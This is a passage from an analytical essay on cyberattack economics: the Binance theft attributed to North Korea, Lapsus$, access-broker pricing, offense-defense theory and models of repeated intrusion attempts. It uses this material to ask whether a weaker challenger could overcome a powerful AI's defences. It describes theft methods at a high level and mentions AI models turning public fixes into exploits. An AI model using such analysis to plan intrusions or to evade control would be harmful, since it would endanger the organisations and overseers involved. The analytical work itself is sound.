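The biggest Ethereum wallet held more than $2.5 billion in 64 different assets. Emptying it this way would have taken 64 signed payments, each another chance for someone to notice. The attackers instead used a feature that Ethereum introduced in May 2025, which lets a wallet sign a standing instruction to follow a program's rules. It is meant for conveniences such as combining ten payments into one. The attackers got Binance's systems to sign such an instruction in favour of their own program. At Tarn, this would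 be an order through the slot telling the bank to accept orders from the burglar as well, after which the burglar would no longer need the clerk or the seal.

Binance's account mentions fifty signing transactions at this stage. Donnelly found that these were versions of the same instruction and that only one took effect. That one gave the attackers control, which they used three minutes and 24 seconds later.

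The speed of the transactions suggests that software ran much of the operation. Eric Jardine, head of research at the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, told Axios that they came too fast and on too large a scale for a person to have approved each one. But the timing doesn't show whether an AI agent was making decisions during the theft, because a script written in advance would produce the same pattern.

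### Why Binance could not shut the attackers out

Binance's monitoring worked. In Greig's account, an internal alert about large transfers came after almost $400 million had left, and another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while the company was starting to investigate. If this order is right, most of the money left after the alert. Staff had to read the alert, work out whether the transfers were genuine and decide whether to halt withdrawals at the world's largest exchange, while the attackers needed about twenty minutes for most of the theft.

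Binance then suspended withdrawals, but this only stopped payments that went through its normal withdrawal system. The attackers had gone directly to the signing service, and they could now move funds out of the largest Ethereum wallet without even using that service.

New keys would not have helped either. According to Donnelly, a standing instruction of this kind stays in force until the same key signs another one that cancels it. So Binance had to get its own wallets to sign cancellations, and because it had no procedure for this, staff had to develop one during the theft. Radar Digital reports that the design of the wallets made this harder. Binance used *distributed signing*, in which no single private key can authorize a transaction. Companies choose such designs so that a thief who breaks into one machine does not get a usable key. But this also meant that on 29 October nobody at Binance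 had a single key that could cancel the attackers' permissions at once.

Meanwhile, the attackers kept taking money. Donnelly found that Binance's operations kept sending funds to the captured wallet after the attackers had emptied it. The wallet also had authority over a separate account, from which the attackers moved about $823 million in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, or roughly 13% of the total loss. A prepared procedure for cancelling permissions might have prevented much of this later loss.

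Being able to cancel the instruction with one click would probably not have saved the rest, because Binance's staff would have had only three minutes and 24 seconds to notice the instruction, understand it and act before $2.53 billion disappeared. The more damaging weakness was that the signing service would sign away control of a whole wallet at the request of a newly installed program. An automatic limit on how much the service could sign in a few minutes, or a mandatory delay before any change of control, would not have depended on how fast people could react. Binance says it has since strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service and its controls on employees' devices.

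The slow response also let the attackers keep control for a while as Binance tried to end it, which none of the Lapsus$ intrusions clearly shows. If the wallet that Binance recovered at 00:10 was the one it had lost at 20:20, the attackers held it for three hours and fifty minutes. They held one wallet, not the whole exchange, so Binance's staff could still freeze withdrawals, replace computers and rebuild the signing systems, and they eventually got the attackers out.

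### Attribution and the totals since 2017

The FBI and other US agencies blamed TraderTraitor within days of the Binance theft, after several blockchain analysis firms had already done so. Kim Yo Jong, speaking for the North Korean government, denied any role and called the accusation "absurd" and an attempt to damage the country's image. She also accused the United States of confiscating stolen cryptocurrency.

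No court has ruled on who was responsible. The methods resemble those of dozens of earlier attacks that investigators have linked to North Korea, but this is weak evidence because other criminals can hold fake job interviews too. The agreement between the FBI and private firms is stronger evidence, although they may be relying on some of the same information. North Korea's involvement seems likely. If so, the thieves had a government's support, and these cases are weaker evidence than Lapsus$ of what a small group can do alone.

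TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency for police forces and companies, published the most recent totals in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* the day after the theft. It attributes 100 incidents since 2017 to North Korea, with losses of about $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. The attributions are the firm's own, but investigators from the United Nations and several governments have also concluded that North Korea has stolen billions from cryptocurrency companies since 2017. They say much of the money pays for its missile programmes.

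A few thefts dominate these totals. Five of the hundred incidents (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) account for $9.1 billion, while the other 95 averaged about $39 million each. Binance alone lost roughly as much as all the other victims combined. TRM Labs calculates that North Korea was responsible for 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, up from 7% in 2020. Without the Binance theft, North Korea's share for 2026 would be a little under half. A single success can therefore make an attacker look far more effective, so the yearly totals are a poor guide to how often the attacks work.

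### Theft by valid authorization

The attackers did not break the cryptography at either Bybit or Binance, and as far as anyone knows they never took a private key to the stolen money. Binance found "no evidence of any wallet private key leak" in the first hours, and its later account describes stolen employee credentials and an access token but no stolen wallet key. Early on, a lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) had suggested that the attackers might have hijacked the system that tells the vault to release money, without taking the vault key.

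At Bybit, several people checked transfers from an offline wallet, and they authorized the theft because a page misled them about what they were signing. At Binance, software paid out from online wallets, and it authorized the theft without any employee having to approve it. It is hard to blame either human approval or automation in particular, because neither the people at Bybit nor the software at Binance could tell a genuine request from a forged one.

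Valid authorization explains the largest recent thefts, but only some of the older ones among TRM Labs' top five. At DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, the attackers got in through its wallet supplier in 2024 by posing as a recruiter and then altered a genuine transfer request, according to the FBI. This combines the fake job offer at Binance with the compromised supplier at Bybit. In the 2022 Ronin theft, however, the attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve withdrawals themselves.

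Strong cryptography pushes attackers towards whatever can send the signer a request. At Binance, this included the computers of a few developers, a server on which they could install programs and an internal AI tool. Even if an exchange makes its keys practically impossible to steal, it is only as secure as the least protected of these systems. For the inference from small attackers to an AI, it matters that the thieves went around the strongest part of the defence, although they did have to get past some working defences, including the security software on the second engineer's computer and the restrictions on who could reach the wallets.

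In 2016, North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank by sending payment orders from the bank's own systems. The orders looked genuine, as the transfers at Binance did, but other banks had to carry them out, and those banks stopped or questioned most of them. The hackers stole $81 million. At Binance, nobody reviewed a payment after the system signed it, so any check on whether the request made sense had to come before signing.

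## How small the attackers really were

Judging an attacker's size means looking at the whole organization behind it, the people who carry out the attack, and whatever they bought or borrowed from others. Lapsus$ looks tiny only if one ignores what it bought. North Korea's hackers belong to a large organization, though perhaps only a handful of them worked on any one theft.

Small groups can break into well-defended organizations largely because they face only a few defenders at the point of attack. When somebody phones the help desk at Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, and pretends to be an employee, one caller faces one clerk. Tarn's sixty security specialists can help only through the rules they gave the clerk beforehand, or by noticing the login later. If Tarn had six hundred specialists, the caller would still reach the same clerk. An AI might change this by handling every call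 as well as the defender's best specialist would.

### What Lapsus$ bought and borrowed

Lapsus$ worked mainly from Britain and Brazil, and the Cyber Safety Review Board received no evidence that any government backed it. The group itself was small enough to count as an under-resourced actor, but it and similar groups in the Board's review drew on outside resources. They bought logins from access brokers, rented servers from cloud companies and mostly used well-known tools that others had built. They also learned of software flaws from online forums, where attackers sometimes shared their discoveries. AI models are the newest outside resource and can supply some of the same skills.

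Lapsus$ also advertised for insiders on its public Telegram channel, which had tens of thousands of followers. It offered up to $20,000 a week, or about $1 million a year, for phone-company access that would let it carry out SIM swaps. This was only an offer, and the Board does not report how many insiders accepted such a sum.

A group that starts with almost nothing can become better equipped with each successful intrusion by using what it takes from one victim to attack others. Some of the groups paid access brokers with cryptocurrency they had stolen or extorted from earlier victims. In at least one case, attackers used code-signing certificates stolen from one victim to get malicious software past another's defences.

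The boundary between Lapsus$ and its suppliers is also unclear. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a 19-year-old just arrested by British police was once a core member of Lapsus$. The site also linked him to a service that sold forged police requests and to a group that sold SIM swaps from a price list. That group and two others like it broke into T-Mobile's network more than 100 times in the second half of 2022. If these allegations are right, some of what Lapsus$ seemed to get from the criminal market came from its own members, including this teenager, who was about 16 at the time.

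Lapsus$ still counts as a small attacker even though it relied on outside help, because its victims did too. A company like Tarn buys nearly all of its security software and hires outside investigators after a break-in. But the Lapsus$ cases show what a small group can do with help from a large criminal market, which is less impressive than doing it alone. A challenger could count on similar help against a superhumanly defended AI only if someone else had already found ways in and was willing to sell them.

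### The market for stolen logins

Access brokers get the logins they sell in many of the ways already described, such as deceiving or bribing employees, and from malware that collects saved passwords. They advertise on criminal forums, stating the kind of access and the victim's revenue.

The security company Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) counted 530 sale threads on five forums in the second half of 2025. The brokers most often sold access through services that employees use to work remotely. About a third of the offers whose permission level Rapid7 could identify came with administrator rights over the victim's whole Windows network. A buyer of one of these can skip most of the lateral movement that took Lapsus$ so much effort. Raj Samani, Rapid7's chief scientist, said that by the time the buyer logs in, "a lot of the heavy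 lifting has already been done".

A few skilled sellers can equip many buyers. On RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum, two accounts posted almost 79% of the sale threads.

Estimates of the price differ widely. The table compares Rapid7's recent figures with those from its previous study, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* summarized. It also includes figures from Cyberint, another security company, and a Chainalysis estimate cited by SANS, a security training organization.

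| Source | Offers covered | Asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Infosecurity Magazine, on Rapid7's earlier study | Three forums, second half of 2024 | Average just over $2,700; 39% between $500 and $1,000 |
| Cyberint | Access to companies, 2024 | Mostly $500 to $3,000, occasionally above $10,000 |
| SANS, citing Chainalysis | 2025 | Average about $671 |
| Rapid7 | Five forums, second half of 2025 | Average $113,275 |
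| Rapid7 | RAMP alone, second half of 2025 | Average almost $6,400 |

The average price of $113,275 is misleading because outliers seem to have inflated it. Prices were by far the highest on DarkForums, a forum that Rapid7 had not included the year before. According to DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?*, a small number of very large listings there distort the average, and typical access still costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

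But the access for sale is typically to a fairly small company. Cyberint found that 60.5% of the listings in 2024 concerned organizations with revenues between $5 million and $50 million, which are unlikely to employ sixty security specialists. Access to bigger victims can cost much more. Dark Reading's *Average Cost to Buy Access to a Compromised Company*, which reports an older survey, mentions a seller who wanted about $460,000 for access to an Australian firm with half a billion dollars in revenue. Sellers on RAMP, however, asked a small fraction of that price for access to organizations with an average revenue of about $440 million. These are all asking prices, and the brokers look up the revenues themselves, so neither the prices nor the revenues are very reliable.

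Even $460,000 is small compared with the cost of defending a large company. If each of Tarn's specialists costs $150,000 a year, Tarn spends $460,000 on them in less than three weeks. But the buyer gets only a foothold, and Tarn may close the account the next day.

### North Korea's hackers

Yeung (2026), in *How North Korea built the world’s best army of hackers*, calls North Korea "one of the poorest and most secretive countries on Earth". The Binance theft was worth 22% of the country's 2025 gross domestic product, according to Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*. That implies an economy of about $29 billion, roughly a thousandth the size of the US economy.

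North Korea nevertheless has a lot of hackers. In October 2024, South Korea's Cyber Operations Command told parliament that the North's cyber unit had some 8,400 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea*, 2024). South Korea had previously estimated 3,000 in 2013 and 6,000 in early 2015 (Arthur, *North Korea doubles cyber effort*, 2015). Estimates for 2019 ranged from 1,800 to 7,000 (extracts from Yeung's article in Slashdot, *How North Korea Built the World's Best Army of Hackers*, 2026). The 2015 figure was for a "workforce", which may include support staff as well as hackers. Outsiders clearly can't count these people precisely, but every estimate is well over a thousand.

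The state also chooses and trains them carefully. According to the extracts on Slashdot, the top 100 computer science students go on to military universities each year, and the best of those then study in China or Russia. Lee reports that specialized training lasts three to five years. Successful hackers receive spacious apartments and large awards in foreign currency, according to the defectors and analysts cited in CNA's *North Korea's army of world-class hackers is secret weapon* (2026). Much of this comes from people who have left the country, so the details may be out of date.

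The government can afford such rewards because hacking pays so well. CSIS's *South Korea's Integrated Cyber Defense Framework* puts illicit cyber activity at roughly 30% of North Korea's foreign currency earnings, while a UN panel estimated half in 2024. The hackers also have no reason to fear arrest at home, since they work for the government. They can keep learning from their mistakes for a whole career, whereas members of Lapsus$ were arrested by British police as teenagers.

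Suppose an exchange employs 400 security specialists. North Korea's 8,400 hackers would outnumber them by 21 to one, but few of those hackers would be targeting that exchange. Some attack South Korean military institutions, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) treats theft, money laundering, fraudulent remote work and attacks on defence companies as separate activities. If one hacker in twenty worked on stealing from exchanges, that would be 420 people, about as many as the exchange has. The exchange's staff would have to protect everything every day against every attacker, while the hackers could spend five months on one team of engineers, as they did at Binance.

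Nobody has published how many people took part in the Binance theft. A dozen people could probably have done the work, which required writing the malware, posing as a recruiter and appearing on video as a chief executive. But the attackers could also draw on the training and experience of a far larger organization, which an independent group of that size would not have.

North Korea therefore does not count as an under-resourced actor when it attacks an exchange. Binance may well have more cash than the hacking units, whose budget is secret, but the attackers did not have far fewer skilled people than the exchange did. The Bybit and Binance thefts do show that a poor state can train enough people to rob a very rich company. This matters for the argument about AI because a challenger could be a state with thousands of specialists and still be much weaker than the AI.

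### Does cyberspace favour the weak?

Political scientists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the internet gives weaker actors an advantage. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Jon Lindsay (2013) criticized what he called the cyber revolution thesis, which holds that it does and that it makes attack easier than defence. His evidence was Stuxnet, a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, and the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the machinery to break it without being noticed. Lindsay concluded that such weapons are hard to build and that they slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones.

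Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argued that the question has no general answer. Her balance applies to one attacker and one defender at a time, and compares two quantities:

- for the attacker, the value of its goal minus the cost of the operation
- for the defender, the value of what it protects minus the cost of defending it

The costs of attack and defense depend mainly on how well each organization can create and manage complicated technology. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers much more than the defenders. But both sides valued their goals at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so cost is unlikely to have been decisive.

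In *No Shortcuts*, Max Smeets (2022) asks why so few states have built an effective military cyber force. He lists five requirements: people, exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), tools, infrastructure and organization. He thinks people matter most and that a state can't make up for a lack of them by buying better software.

The Cyber Safety Review Board seems to contradict all three. Its chair and deputy chair wrote that "teenagers are compromising well-defended organizations". Lapsus$ met Smeets's requirements poorly. It could rent infrastructure and borrow exploits and tools, but it had few people and hardly any organization. KrebsOnSecurity reports that its leader once posted another member's real name and phone number in a public chat room.

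Most of the contradiction arises because the two sides have different operations in mind. Lindsay's main case, which Slayton also analysed, was the secret physical sabotage of one particular plant. Smeets was writing about forces that a government can order against a target of its choice. Lapsus$ stole data from companies that were connected to the internet, and if one company kept it out, it could try another. It polled its followers on whom to attack next. A commander ordered to disable a particular air-defence system on a particular night cannot switch to an easier target.

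The two sides also agree more than they first appear to. Slayton attributed attackers' success largely to defenders' poor management and attackers' simpler goals, which fits the Board's finding that some companies kept administrators' passwords in spreadsheets. The Board also implied that better-resourced attackers are more dangerous when it asked how companies breached so easily by a loose group that included several juveniles could expect to withstand well-resourced criminals and states.

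How far the success of thieves carries over to harder operations is still disputed. The Binance theft falls between ordinary theft and those operations, since the attackers stuck with one target for months and needed a precise result, but took most of the money in about twenty minutes. North Korea developed this ability after decades of training people, which supports Smeets's argument.

Stealing a file from an AI company could resemble a Lapsus$ operation, especially if the attackers could choose among several companies. A challenger trying to unseat a particular AI could not switch to an easier target, and would have to keep control or do irreparable damage. Stuxnet is a closer comparison for such an attack, but its attacker was the stronger side, and Iran still replaced the roughly one thousand centrifuges it lost and went on enriching uranium.

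## Why repeated attempts favour the attacker, and when they do not

An attacker who can't switch to an easier target can still try the same one again. This helps even a weak attacker, because one success is enough. According to *Defense in Depth* (2019), the defender succeeds only if every attacker fails. Within a single intrusion, however, the defender has the advantage, because the attacker must get through several stages and blocking any one of them stops the intrusion.

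### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A small chance of success per attempt (*p*) doesn't protect a defender for long. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the attacker has a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and over 99% in five hundred.

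Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. According to Greig, these included fake job offers, tampered browser extensions and malicious video-conferencing tools. If the October theft is the one success in 58 attempts, *p* is about 1.7%, and the formula gives a chance of about 63.5% of at least one breach in 58 attempts.

This is only an illustration. Any record of one success in *n* attempts gives roughly 63% if *n* is large, because (1 − 1/*n*)^*n* approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, so one success in 5,800 attempts would have given the same answer. The estimate of *p* is also very rough. Even if the 58 attempts were a fair sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for *p* would run from about 0.04% to 9%, which puts the chance of a breach in 58 attempts anywhere from 2.5% to more than 99%.

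The sample is also biased, because Binance did the counting and could include only the attempts it noticed. It is unclear what the company treats as a single attempt, or as stopping one. The June infection may be among the 57 attempts, although it showed the attackers which people worked on the wallets.

Binance is also the example here only because the hackers got in. If ten exchanges had each faced 58 attempts and only Binance had lost money, *p* would be one in 580, a tenth of the first estimate, and each exchange would have had about a 10% chance of a breach. Choosing between 10% and 63.5% would require attempt counts from exchanges that kept the attackers out.

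### When attempts are not independent

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that the attempts in today's large automated attacks typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. If a thousand copies of a program try the same old flaw at Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, and Tarn has installed the fix, all thousand fail, so the attacker has in effect made one attempt. The formula applies only to attempts that differ enough for one to work where another failed. People can vary their attacks, but slowly. Lohn expects AI to let attackers launch original attacks in large numbers, which would bring the real odds closer to those the formula gives.

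Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a new flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) cite several studies of real incidents that support this in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. In their model, each attack temporarily raises the rate of further attacks. With the settings from one of their simulations, each attack directly triggers 0.6 others on average, so ten unprompted attacks lead to an average of 25 in total.

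For the same average number of attempts per year, bursts make a year without any breach more likely. Quiet years have few attempts, and in a bad year many attempts come after somebody has already got in. But this assumes that *p* stays the same during a burst. If fifty alerts reach Tarn's security team in one afternoon, the team will probably check each one less carefully.

### Several stages in one attempt

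Suppose an intruder at Tarn has to get through five stages unseen: getting a foothold, finding a password, reaching an administrator's account, opening the design files and copying them out. An intruder with a 70% chance at each stage gets through all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). With a 50% chance at each stage, that falls to 3%.

Lohn combines this with repeated attempts. If each of *k* barriers lets the intruder through with probability *s*, one attempt succeeds with probability *s*^*k*, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*^*k*)^*n*. The table shows the results for five barriers.

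| Chance at each stage | One attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Repeated attempts help an intruder get past mediocre barriers but do very little against good ones. An intruder who must pass five stages in a single attempt, with a 50% chance at each, will probably fail the first ten attempts but will almost certainly succeed within a hundred. If the chance at each stage is 10%, a hundred attempts give the intruder only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

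Adding barriers works as well as strengthening them. If each barrier stops half of all intruders, each added barrier roughly doubles the attempts needed for the same chance of success, so going from five barriers to ten offsets about 32 times as many attempts. In Lohn's example, ten barriers each fail 43% of the time, and the chance that any of five attackers gets through is one in a thousand. By the same formula, Tarn would need about 17 more barriers to be equally safe from a million times as many attackers.

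Lohn considers this encouraging for defenders, and mathematically it is, but a company would find it hard to add 17 more barriers. Lohn concedes that each one may slow down work, annoy users or cost money. The barriers also have to be independent, and the approvals at Bybit were not, because all the signers looked at the same altered page.

The calculation is too pessimistic for the defender in one respect, because it assumes that every barrier is equally strong. If an intruder's chances of passing five barriers are 95%, 95%, 95%, 45% and 20%, the average is still 70%, but the chance of passing all five is only 8% instead of 17%. A barrier that never failed would make the others unnecessary if every route went through it, but some routes bypassed Binance's cryptography.

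### Intruders who learn from failure

In the calculations so far, an intruder who fails has to start again from the beginning, having learned nothing. Lohn also considers an intruder who learns from failure. In the extreme case, each barrier stops the intruder once and the intruder can always defeat it afterwards, so ten attempts are enough to get through five barriers.

In a less extreme example, each try at one of Tarn's five barriers has a one-in-five chance of success. An intruder who must start over after every failure gets through all five once in 3,125 attempts, on average. Now suppose the intruder can retry a barrier after failing, but each failed try has a one-in-ten chance of alerting Tarn, which then throws the intruder out and repairs everything.

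At each barrier, the intruder gets through immediately with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the attempt fails unnoticed and the intruder can try again from the same position. The chance *q* of eventually passing the barrier therefore satisfies *q* = 0.2 + 0.72*q*, which gives 71%. The chance of passing all five barriers is 19%, about 580 times the chance for the intruder who has to start over.

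Lohn's own formula for this case uses the average number of tries an intruder needs, which would put the risk here at 12%. That is too low, because the intruders who get through unnoticed are disproportionately those who happened to need few tries. With more attackers, there will be more of these lucky intruders.

Tarn can respond by detecting more failed attempts. If one failed attempt in five triggers the alarm instead of one in ten, the intruder's chance of success falls from 19% to 5%. Making every barrier twice as hard to pass would have about the same effect, reducing the chance from 19% to 4%. If half of the failed attempts triggered the alarm, the chance would be 0.4%.

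This assumes that removing the intruder undoes everything the intruder gained, but that did not happen at Binance in June. A company can change some of the things an intruder has learned about, such as passwords, but it can't easily change who works there or how its systems fit together.

The number of attempts an attacker gets also depends on the consequences of failure. North Korea's hackers face few consequences when they fail, but a challenger trying to unseat an AI would find it hard to fail without being noticed, and might get very few attempts.

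In Lohn's model, if attack and defence both become ten times faster, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but an attacker can make ten times as many in a year. The two sides may not speed up equally, however. Defenders can slow some actions down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones, and attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

### How much security is worth buying

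Companies can lower *p* by spending money, but at some point extra security costs more than it saves. In the model from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), a company should keep spending only as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar.

To keep the example simple, assume that one attack is certain to come. Let *L* be the loss if it succeeds, *v* the chance that it succeeds without extra spending, and *S* the chance that it succeeds after the company spends *z* dollars. The company chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

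(*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

Whether repeated attempts favour the attacker depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk of a breach. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, in its simplest form, is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *v* is the chance of a breach with no spending, *S* is the chance after spending *z* dollars, and *a* measures how effective the spending is. With *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 25%. Reducing it to 5% takes $900,000 in total, and reducing it to 0.5% takes $9.9 million.

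The last dollar spent on security saves *avL*/(*az* + 1)² dollars. Setting this equal to one gives *az* + 1 = √(*avL*). If the company has $100 million at stake, the square root is about 22.4, so it should spend about $2.1 million and accept a remaining risk of 2.2%. It could afford to reduce the risk further, but that would cost more than it saved.

If the stake is 10,000 times larger, at $1 trillion, the best amount to spend is about $224 million, which leaves a risk of 0.022%. That risk is a hundred times smaller because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the stake. A breach at a company may therefore have more to do with how much it was sensible to spend than with the limits of defence. This matters if an AI has far more to lose than any company.

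The size of the risk reduction depends heavily on the formula. Gordon and Loeb also analyse *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), under which each additional dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage. The table compares the two formulas with the same *v* and *a*.

| Stake | Formula for the breach chance | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | *v*/(*az* + 1) | $2.1 million | 2.2% |
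| $100 million | *v*^(*az* + 1) | $0.84 million | 0.14% |
| $1 trillion | *v*/(*az* + 1) | $224 million | 0.022% |
| $1 trillion | *v*^(*az* + 1) | $2.2 million | 0.000014% |

Both formulas satisfy Gordon and Loeb's general conditions, but for the larger stake their results differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, sees no reason to assume that either kind of formula describes any real system. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

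These are also the risks from a single attack. A company that faced 58 independent attacks would have a 73% chance of at least one breach if the risk per attack were 2.2%, and a 1.3% chance if it were 0.022%. A company that expected 58 attacks would spend more than $2.1 million, but the basic model allows for only one.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both kinds of formula, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without extra security. In the $100 million example, the expected loss is $50 million, so the limit is about $18.4 million, far more than the $2.1 million the company should spend.

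Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every formula that meets their conditions. Willemson showed that it doesn't by constructing one for which the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson also showed that this share can get arbitrarily close to 100% if one technical condition, on how smoothly the risk declines, is relaxed.

For example, if $49 million would remove the whole risk, with each dollar removing an equal share, every dollar would save about $1.02 of the $50 million expected loss, so the company should spend the whole $49 million. The 37% limit depends on returns diminishing in a particular way. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the rule to a wide range of formulas, and the exceptions that Willemson and Hausken each found arise when Lelarge's assumptions fail.

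A more serious weakness is that the model's attacker doesn't react to anything. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes an attacker who also weighs costs against gains. The best level of spending can then be as high as the entire potential loss, and the original model's spending levels are often too low. Callegaro and colleagues add that security loses value as technology changes, so a company has to keep paying for it. In their simulations, companies did better by adjusting their spending as attacks arrived than by fixing it in advance.

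Gordon and Loeb also expressly exclude catastrophic losses. The company in their model considers only average costs, so it would be indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. An owner who would be ruined by the larger loss should pay more than that company would to avoid the risk. The 37% rule is therefore no guide to how much an AI or a government should spend to avoid losing everything.

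### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a model of software flaws to show that more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes *D*. Each flaw that the attacker finds has a *D*/*N* chance of being one that the defender has fixed, so the attacker can expect to be left with this many zero-days:

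*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker keeps 9 that the defender has not found, because the two sides have mostly found different ones. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when the defender has found all 100.

A weaker attacker finds fewer flaws but benefits from the same pattern. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the attacker finds one for every ten that the defender finds. When the defender has found and fixed 90, the attacker has found nine, of which an average of 0.9 will still be unfixed. If one flaw is enough to get in, the defender has to find very nearly all of them to be safe, even with a tenfold advantage.

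Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. They argue that the pattern appears whenever four conditions hold:

- a fully defended point is practically safe
- with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point
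- with less investment, the attacker can find gaps
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but one gap is enough for some success

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because some interceptors always miss and a navy can't fill the whole sky around a ship with them. If the attacker keeps adding missiles and the defender keeps adding interceptors in the same proportion, more and more missiles get through.

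### Testing the prediction on Firefox

The web browser Firefox offers a partial test of whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws in their software. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, uses advanced AI models to find and fix flaws, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This suggests that Mozilla had not come close to finding them all.

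Mozilla clearly hadn't found every flaw, but the 81 new ones don't show what share it had found. Estimating that share requires knowing how much the model's findings overlap with Mozilla's, and the count of 81 excludes any overlap. For example, if the model searched an old version of Firefox and Mozilla had independently found 90 of every 100 flaws that turned up, Mozilla had probably found about 90% of the flaws of that kind.

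The number of flaws Mozilla publishes doesn't settle the matter either. Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it discovers internally, instead of grouping several together, so the count can rise without any change in the software. Braun and Kerschbaumer also warn that companies don't have to assign public identification numbers to flaws they discover internally.

Firefox also shows a problem with the first condition. In the model, a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. But Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before all users have received the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM 5.3, an AI model anyone can download. Using published fixes, it produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases.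 An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The victim only had to open a web page, and the attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords.

Finding more flaws can temporarily give attackers more to exploit, even when the defender finds them first. Mozilla has released updates faster since September 2026, which gives attackers less time to exploit them. The model assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers constantly add new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to have a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

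The evidence from Firefox is consistent with the first half of the prediction, that more searching can help attackers. It doesn't yet show the second half, in which defenders have found so many flaws that attackers are left with almost none. That may still happen, especially if both sides' AI tools tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such an overlap would help the defender, who could fix the flaws the attacker was going to find.

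Garfinkel and Dafoe model software flaws and leave social engineering to future work. Most of the intrusions described earlier began with a deceived employee, and it is harder to see how a defender could eliminate that weakness. If Tarn trained its 9,000 employees so well that only one in a thousand would give a password to a convincing caller, about nine still would, and new people join every month. As long as one deceived employee is enough to let the intruder in, social engineering looks more like missile defence than a search for a fixed number of flaws.

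## Attacks that failed and the defences that stopped them

An intruder can deceive an employee and still not get enough to access the company's systems. In July 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake login page, but Cloudflare (2022) reported that the attackers could not log in. Failed attacks like this can show which defences work, but few become public.

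### Why a list of breaches gives no success rate

Companies seldom have a reason to announce the attacks they stop, and newspapers seldom have a reason to report them. Calculating a success rate requires a count of all attempts, so a longer list of breaches would not be enough. Ten famous breaches could be the result of twenty attempts or twenty thousand. Many successful attacks stay hidden too. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that some organizations hesitate to share information about attacks because they worry about lawsuits, regulators and their reputation. It also cites a survey in which only 34% of respondents believed their suppliers would tell them about a breach.

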